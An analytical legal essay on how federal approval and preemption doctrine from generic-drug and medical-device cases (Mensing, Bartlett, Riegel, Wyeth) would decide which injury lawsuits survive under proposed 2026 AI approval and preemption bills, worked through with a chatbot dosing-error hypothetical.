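Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had prescriptions for Reglan, a brand-name stomach drug, but their pharmacists gave them the generic version, metoclopramide. Both women took it for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. Some studies found the disorder in up to 29% of patients who took the drug that long. The label had mentioned the disorder since 1985, but the FDA did not order its strongest kind of warning until 2009. The women claimed that the generic makers should have warned of the danger sooner and more clearly.

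In the U.S. Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc., et al. v. Mensing* (2011), generic drug makers relied on the duty of sameness, the federal rule that a generic drug must carry the same label as its brand-name equivalent. This rule comes from the Hatch-Waxman Amendments of 1984, which created the abbreviated application for generics. The FDA interpreted the duty as continuing after approval, so a generic maker could use the "changes being effected" process only to match a new brand-name label or follow the FDA's instructions. It also couldn't send doctors a letter with a substantial new warning, because the FDA treated such letters as labeling.

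But the FDA also said that a generic maker that learned of a danger had to ask the agency for help. If the FDA agreed, it would work with the brand-name maker on a new label for both products. The generic makers denied they had any duty to ask, though they admitted they could have. The federal government supported the patients.

The Court ruled for the makers 5–4. Justice Thomas assumed that they had a duty to ask the FDA, but held that asking would not have satisfied state law, which required a safer label. He wrote that the test for impossibility is whether a company could "independently" do what state law requires. Wyeth could change its label on its own, but a generic maker needed the FDA to agree and the brand-name maker to change its label first. Thomas argued that if the possibility of others acting counted, a company could always have asked the FDA to rewrite its regulations or Congress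 to amend the statute, and state and federal law would almost never conflict.

Justice Sotomayor's dissent answered this last point well. Asking the FDA to approve a new label is different from asking for a new law, because federal rules already provided a procedure for it. She also noted that Wyeth had less freedom than Thomas suggested, since the FDA could reject its new warning afterwards. The Court had required Wyeth to prove that the FDA would have rejected it, and she would have required the same proof from generic makers. Under her test, they could win by showing that the FDA had refused a request, had not yet answered one when the patient was injured, or had already considered the evidence and left the label unchanged. These makers had not asked the FDA for a new label, so in her view they had shown only that compliance might have been impossible.

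Unlike a generic maker, Wyeth could have warned doctors while it waited for the FDA to decide on a label change. That justifies treating them differently during the wait, but it is a weaker reason to protect a generic maker that never asked the FDA for a change.

### How a design claim became a warning claim

Karen Bartlett tried to avoid the warning problem by suing over the drug itself. In December 2004 her doctor prescribed a brand-name painkiller for her shoulder, and the pharmacist dispensed generic sulindac made by Mutual Pharmaceutical. She developed toxic epidermal necrolysis, a rare skin reaction. The skin on about 60% of her body burned away or became open wounds. She spent months in an induced coma, had 12 eye operations and was left nearly blind.

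The trial judge dismissed her failure-to-warn claim because her doctor admitted he had not read the label. The jury then found for her on the design-defect claim and awarded her more than $21 million. Her experts had testified that sulindac carried a higher risk of the reaction than similar painkillers and had no apparent advantage to make up for it.

In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award 5–4. Justice Alito began with New Hampshire's design law, under which juries decide whether a product's danger outweighs its usefulness. They consider how useful the product is, whether the maker could have reduced the danger, and whether it gave an effective warning. Mutual could not make sulindac more useful or less dangerous, because federal law required it to use the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug. Sulindac is also a single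 molecule, so changing it would produce a different drug. That left only the warning, and *Mensing* had established that a generic maker can't change its warning on its own. Alito concluded that New Hampshire law required Mutual to make a change that federal law prohibited.

This reasoning fits Bartlett's case badly. A better label would not have helped her, since her doctor never read the one he had. Sotomayor pointed out that the trial judge had told jurors not to hold Mutual liable for failing to change its warning. They could consider the label only to decide whether it made an otherwise dangerous drug acceptable. In her view, New Hampshire had ordered Mutual only to compensate people injured by an unreasonably dangerous drug, which the company could do without breaking federal law.

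The appeals court had reasoned that Mutual could obey both laws by not selling sulindac. Alito rejected this because it would defeat almost every claim of impossibility. By that reasoning, the generic makers in *Mensing* could have stopped selling metoclopramide, and a grower facing conflicting avocado rules could stop selling avocados. He wrote that the Court's cases presume a company does not have to "cease acting altogether" to avoid liability.

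Alito was right that the argument, taken literally, would leave little of impossibility preemption. But Sotomayor had a good reply for design claims. The point of such a claim can be that nobody should sell the product as it is, and federal approval allows a company to sell a drug but doesn't require it to. Companies withdrew more than 75 drugs and drug products for safety reasons between 1969 and 2002. She thought the Court should have asked the obstacle preemption question, whether driving sulindac from the market would frustrate a federal purpose.

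Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, took a similar approach in a separate dissent. He would normally have given weight to the FDA's views on that question, but the agency had held no hearings and had kept changing its position. The government had supported preemption in *Levine*, opposed it in *Mensing* and supported it again in *Bartlett*. Breyer saw no convincing evidence that withdrawing sulindac from New Hampshire, or paying damages there, would seriously harm the federal system.

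The majority left open one possible route for patients. Federal law prohibits selling even an approved drug if it is dangerous when used as the label directs. Alito declined to decide whether a state design claim could survive if it matched that prohibition, at least where the patient has significant new evidence that the FDA had not seen. Bartlett's jury had not considered whether such evidence showed the drug to be that dangerous.

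### Two patients and one molecule

Suppose two people take metoclopramide for three years and develop the same movement disorder. Both were prescribed Reglan, but one pharmacist dispensed Reglan and the other dispensed a generic. The patient who took Reglan can sue Reglan's maker for failing to strengthen the warning, unless the maker can show that the FDA refused a stronger one. The patient who took the generic can't bring that claim against the company that made her pills, although they had the same active ingredient and label. Justice Thomas acknowledged in *Mensing* that the distinction "makes little sense" from the patients' perspective, but said that Congress had created it by regulating brand-name and generic makers differently.

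Patients often have no say in whether they get a generic. Every state lets pharmacists substitute generics, some require it, and insurance plans encourage it. Generics made up 75% of prescriptions in 2009, according to Sotomayor's dissent. She also cited studies finding that between a third and a half of generic drugs no longer had a brand-name version on the market. No current seller of those drugs faces lawsuits for failing to warn, so none has that incentive to look for new dangers. The majority thought the problem was smaller, because the FDA had said that important new information about older drugs seldom appears. Metoclopramide was an exception, since its strongest warning came 29 years after the FDA approved it.

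Patients who take generics can still bring some claims. They could sue over a contaminated batch, as brand-name patients could, because federal and state law both prohibit contamination. A generic maker may also be liable if it fails to copy an improvement to the brand-name label. In 2004, Reglan's label was updated to say that treatment should not exceed 12 weeks. In *Fulgenzi v. PLIVA* (2013), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit let a patient sue a generic maker that had allegedly not added this statement. The duty of sameness supported her claim because federal law also required the generic maker to add it.

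The Reglan patient's advantage is also mostly limited to claims about warnings, because even a brand-name maker needs the FDA's permission to make major changes to the formula. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit relied on *Bartlett* to reject a design claim over a brand-name contraceptive patch.

### Attempts to close the gap

In November 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers strengthen their warnings the same way brand-name makers can. The generic and brand-name labels could have differed while the agency decided what both should say. The FDA recognized that the change might let patients sue generic makers again, because those companies could then change their warnings on their own. Generic makers objected that the liability would raise prices and drive some drugs off the market, and that conflicting labels would confuse doctors. The FDA withdrew the proposal in December 2018.

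Some patients have instead sued the brand-name maker over the generic drug's label. They argue that the brand-name company writes the warning, knows that generic makers must copy it, and is the only company that can improve it without waiting for FDA approval. Most courts have rejected these claims on the grounds that a company should not have to pay for injuries from a product it neither made nor sold. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit rejected Mensing's own claim against Reglan's makers under Minnesota law in 2009.

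State courts that have considered the question more recently have disagreed:

| State | Decision on brand-name makers' liability for generic labels |
|---|---|
| Alabama | The state supreme court allowed such claims in 2013 and again in 2014; the legislature ended them in 2015 |
| Iowa | The state supreme court rejected them in 2014 |
| California | The state supreme court allowed negligence claims in 2017, even against a company that had sold its rights to the drug before the patient took it |
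| Massachusetts | The state's highest court allowed claims in 2018 only where the brand-name maker acted recklessly |
| West Virginia | The state supreme court rejected them in 2018 |

The California rule puts responsibility on the company that wrote the label, which gives it a reason to write better warnings. But the rule can make that company pay for injuries in a market it has mostly lost to competitors. Galasso and Luo's work on implant suppliers suggests that liability is risky when it falls on a company with so little stake in the product. The Massachusetts rule reduces that risk but leaves patients without compensation when the brand-name maker was merely careless.

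Even where a court allows such a claim, the brand-name maker can still argue that the FDA refused to allow the warning. Stewart Dolin died by suicide in 2010 while taking a generic version of the antidepressant Paxil. His widow sued GlaxoSmithKline, which was responsible for the brand-name label, and a jury awarded her $3 million. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit overturned the verdict because the FDA had rejected the company's attempt to keep a warning about suicide risk in adults.

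## Which lawsuits would survive if AI models needed federal approval?

As of December 2026, no federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model, and the government relies on voluntary arrangements. A June executive order invited developers to submit their most advanced models, known as frontier models, for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

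These promises don't displace state law, because only federal law can do that. A developer that keeps them can still add any safeguard or warning a jury might expect. But the promises could matter as evidence, since a developer would show the jury a clean audit and an injured user would point to a broken commitment.

The government has also used binding powers. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes one case in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic found the order so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for weeks. Londoño called the result a "licensing system in disguise". But an order restricting who may use a model doesn't include a finding that the model gives safe medical advice,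 so it would rarely conflict with a state duty to make that advice safer.

### "Law" and "requirement" in the House bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have published the most detailed proposals. Their June draft, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any "law or regulation specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that this would have included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The clause would not have blocked lawsuits by injured people, because the draft provided that nothing in the section "abridges or alters any remedy existing under the common law of any State".

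Most tort claims would probably have survived even without that sentence, because the draft's wording closely matches the phrase that did not bar common-law suits in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*. In that case, Rex Sprietsma's wife died when an outboard motor's propeller struck her, and he claimed that Mercury Marine should have fitted a guard.

Mercury relied on the statute's wording and on the Coast Guard's 1990 decision, made after a long study, not to require propeller guards. The Court unanimously held that declining to require a guard is different from deciding that boats should not have one. By the same reasoning, if an AI regulator considered a medical safeguard and chose not to require it, a jury could usually still fault the developer for omitting it.

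In July, Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would bar any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that places new substantive obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan presented this as narrower preemption, and it does cover a narrower range of subjects. However, the new clause uses the word "requirement", which the Supreme Court read in *Riegel* to include tort duties, and it omits the sentence protecting common-law remedies.

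The change hardly matters for ordinary injuries. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Harm to one user from a chatbot's advice falls well outside that definition. The harder case would be a suit claiming that a developer should have disclosed its test results, brought by the families of people killed in a chemical attack that its model helped to plan. The developer would argue that a verdict for the families imposes a disclosure requirement.

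The families would have the better argument. The bill spares "generally applicable" requirements that do not target AI developers, and an old common-law duty is hardly a "new" obligation. The bill also gives the licensed organizations that assess developers explicit immunity from suits over catastrophic harm, except for willful misconduct. Congress could have given developers the same immunity if it had wanted to protect them. But in *Riegel*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a general duty escapes preemption merely because it covers every product, so a developer would have some support for its position. Restoring the June sentence would prevent years of litigation over this question.

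The FRONTIER Act would let developers release a model without federal approval, although the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict one that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The licensed organizations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced that risk enough for their models' benefits to outweigh it. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but these assessments would cover only catastrophic harms, and a favorable report would not license the sale of a particular model. The bill went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

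### Proposals without settled text

Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that comes closer to an approval system. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge its decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether "state AI laws" would include jury verdicts, or whether injured people could sue under the new federal duty.

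The government might also have the power to block releases without a duty to approve them. If it then examines a few models and lets the rest through without comment, a developer can't easily treat that inaction as a federal decision about safety. *Sprietsma* suggests that courts would want a clearer federal policy before displacing state law.

Democrats have proposed giving the government 45 days' access to a model before its release. The proposal's effect on lawsuits would depend on any preemption clause and on whether the government had to reach a finding about safety in that time. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covered two other plans released on the same day: a House Democrat's draft to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, and a framework on catastrophic risks from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

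Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer followed on November 19 with an outline of a bipartisan plan, not a bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline can't settle which lawsuits would survive, because that can depend on a statute's exact wording, as it did in *Sprietsma*, where the word "a" was part of the reason for the result.

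### Why a savings clause may not be enough

The June draft provided only that nothing "in this section" affects common-law remedies, so that protection didn't extend to the draft's many other sections. The FRONTIER Act limits its savings clause in the same way. A developer could therefore accept that the preemption section doesn't bar a lawsuit, but argue that the lawsuit conflicts with a federal rule issued under another section.

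Honda won *Geier* in roughly this way, by 5–4, despite the savings clause in the car safety statute. Regulators had wanted manufacturers to introduce a mix of airbags, automatic seatbelts and other devices gradually, starting with 10% of their new cars. A jury that required airbags in every car would have prevented both the mix and the gradual introduction.

An AI regulator might want to run a similar experiment. It could let developers choose whether a chatbot refuses questions about medicines, answers them with citations to a drug reference, or sends the user to a pharmacist, and then compare the results. A verdict that only refusal was reasonable would interfere with that comparison. To block the lawsuit under *Williamson v. Mazda*, the developer would still have to show that preserving the choice was a significant aim of the regulator, which would be hard if the regulator had allowed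 the choice only because it saw no reason to pick one method.

A drafter who wants to preserve these lawsuits should apply the savings clause to the whole statute and to every rule, order and approval under it, and should mention implied preemption by name. Even then, a claim that a developer should have added something a federal order had forbidden might not survive, because courts would be reluctant to conclude that Congress meant to let states punish companies for obeying federal law.

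### One injury under four regimes

Consider a man with arthritis who asks a chatbot how to take methotrexate. Patients with arthritis take this drug once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can be fatal. The chatbot tells him to take it daily, and he becomes seriously ill. He makes three claims:

- The developer should have designed the model to check doses against a drug reference.
- It should have warned users that the model makes dosing errors.
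- It had switched off a medical filter that the approved specification required.

No court has applied an AI approval statute, so the results below are inferences from the drug, device and pesticide cases. They assume that state law treats the chatbot as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, at least for defects in the app itself.

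| Regime | Defective design | Failure to warn | Departure from the approved specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, with a preemption clause like the one for devices | Fails if the review covered medical advice | Fails if the review covered medical warnings | Survives as a parallel claim |
| Access or notice, with no safety finding | Survives | Survives | No approved specification exists, but he can sue if the chatbot departed from the developer's own design |
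| Full review, with no clause and freedom to add safeguards | Survives for safeguards the developer could have added alone | Survives unless the agency refused the warning | Survives |
| Suit against a deployer that may not alter the approved model | Fails | Fails for approved warnings; survives for text the deployer controls | Survives if the deployer removed the filter or ran the wrong version |

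The preemption clause in the top row would protect the developer most, but *Durnell* suggests that the extent of that protection depends on what the agency examined. If an AI agency tested only for help with weapons and cyberattacks, its approval would not reflect any judgment about methotrexate.

Medtronic had to sell its catheter as approved, whichever feature a patient complained about. If an AI statute likewise prohibited any change to an approved model, the developer could reply that every design claim would require a different model from the one the agency approved. If the agency's testing were also narrow, the statute could protect developers against claims about dangers that no official had considered. Congress could avoid this by limiting preemption to the risks that the agency evaluated.

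The man's claim about the missing filter survives, but he can bring it only if he finds out that the filter was missing. The FRONTIER Act could make that difficult, as a confidential approval file did for the Sprint Fidelis patients, because it would exempt assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act and let developers redact the public versions to protect trade secrets and security.

If the government has access to a model but makes no finding about its safety, its review resembles the clearance in *Lohr*. Even if the government tested the model, a jury verdict against the developer wouldn't contradict any federal conclusion about safety. *Buckman* would probably still bar the man from basing his case on a claim that the developer misled the agency during testing.

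*Wyeth v. Levine* is the closest precedent if the law has no preemption clause and the developer may add safeguards. To defeat the warning claim, the developer would have to meet the *Albrecht* test. The design claim depends on which change the man says the developer should have made. A developer can often add a filter or route risky questions elsewhere without retraining the model. Londoño noted that Fable returned to the public with new guardrails and handed more requests to weaker models. But if retraining needed new approval, a claim that the developer should have retrained the model would probably fail for the same reason Karen Bartlett's did.

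If a pharmacy chain offered the chatbot under its own name and federal law forbade it to alter the approved model, the chain would be in the position of the generic drug makers in *Mensing*, which could not change their labels independently. *Bartlett* also suggests that the chain wouldn't have to stop offering the chatbot. It might still be liable for things it controls, such as statements on its website that customers should rely on the chatbot instead of asking a pharmacist.

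The man would be better off than a patient who takes a generic drug, because he could also sue the developer. The usual objection to suing a brand-name company over a generic, that it didn't make the product, wouldn't apply because the developer made the model that hurt him. But if federal law shields the developer too, he might have nobody to sue over the design.

### What medical software adds

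Many forms of review fall between those in *Lohr* and *Riegel*. *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024) concerned one of these, De Novo classification. The Dexcom G6 is a sensor worn on the skin that measures glucose and sends the readings to a phone or receiver. When the FDA classified the G6 in 2018, it set special controls that included numerical accuracy standards. At low glucose levels, for example, the maker must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% of readings fall within 15 milligrams per deciliter of the true value.

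A federal trial court in Louisiana treated these controls as requirements specific to the device and held that they preempted state claims. A lighter review can therefore protect manufacturers from state claims if it ends in detailed conditions. The decision does not bind other courts, and its reasoning is stronger for some claims than for others. A jury that demanded greater accuracy would be replacing the FDA's accuracy requirement with its own, but a verdict that an alarm was too quiet might not contradict the FDA if the controls didn't cover volume.

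The same issue would arise with AI approval. An agency that required a model to refuse 99% of requests for help with nerve agents would have made a specific decision about nerve agents but not about methotrexate. A general statement that the model was "acceptably safe" should not count as a decision about methotrexate either.

The rules for medical software also provide a way to handle updates. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what the risks are. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain a glucose alarm on new data every six months and release each version only if it misses no more dangerous lows than the last.

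Under a preemption clause like the one for devices, an update that followed one of these plans would arguably keep its protection, because the agency had approved that kind of change. If the developer skipped tests it had promised in the plan, an injured user would have a fairly straightforward parallel claim. Without such a clause, a plan would weaken the developer's defense, because the developer could not argue that it needed permission for an improvement the agency had already allowed.

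Planning updates in advance is much easier for a glucose alarm than for a general-purpose model, because the alarm has one task and a measurable error rate. Retraining a chatbot to write better code might change how it answers questions about medicines, and the developer might not think to test for that.

### Should approval protect developers from suits?

Supporters of preemption usually begin with uniformity. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argued that a federal AI framework must be preemptive because a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". This is a fair argument for displacing conflicting state statutes but a weaker one for displacing tort claims. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft showed that the two can be separated, since it would displace statutes and leave the common law in place. Juries reach different verdicts on the same product,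 but manufacturers of cars and kitchen appliances have long dealt with this.

The better argument for a shield from lawsuits is Justice Scalia's point that the people a product helps are not represented in court. If a chatbot answers a million questions about medicines and gets a few dangerously wrong, the jury meets one of the people it harmed but none of those who learned from it that two of their drugs should not be mixed. An expert agency could compare the two groups, and might reasonably approve a model that makes some serious errors because many users would otherwise get no advice at all. A developer that faced a large verdict for each error might make its model refuse every medical question.

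This argument assumes that the agency has made the comparison competently. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively on the FDA, and Carson Ezell gave reasons to doubt this in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined approval regulation as government licensing that depends on required experiments, and found several ways in which a simple version would fit frontier AI badly:

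- It is hard to define the product. A drug is a molecule at a certain dose, whereas a developer can combine one model with many tools, instructions and safeguards.
- Nobody can attach reliable probabilities to some of the harms, or even list them all, so regulators may not know which experiments to require.
- Some harms can spread far beyond the person who uses the model.
- Several companies may train, adapt and deploy the same model, so approval of one company's work may reveal little about the final product.

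Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic. It proposes requiring approval for only the largest AI projects, once before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. This answers part of the objection, because the agency would not depend on one test of a finished product and smaller developers would avoid the burden. But the paper also lists reliable experiments and clear standards for deployment among the main unsolved difficulties. An agency would need both before its approval deserved the deference that the FDA's received in *Riegel*.

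*Certified Safe* is therefore a better argument for requiring approval than for protecting approved developers from lawsuits. An agency can usefully stop the most dangerous models even if it can't certify that the others are safe. Lawsuits would still reveal harms that the agency could not, because some harms appear only after millions of people have used a model in ways that no tester tried. The studies of medical devices suggest that the threat of lawsuits delays products, but only to a limited extent when the manufacturer is the one facing it.

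Tort law, for its part, is poorly suited to the largest harms. If a disaster killed thousands of people, the damages could exceed everything the developer owned, and compensation would come too late to prevent the deaths. Federal review has the most to offer for these risks, and most of the congressional proposals concentrate on them. But a review aimed at pandemics and cyberattacks would be an odd basis for deciding whether a man with arthritis can sue over his dose of methotrexate.
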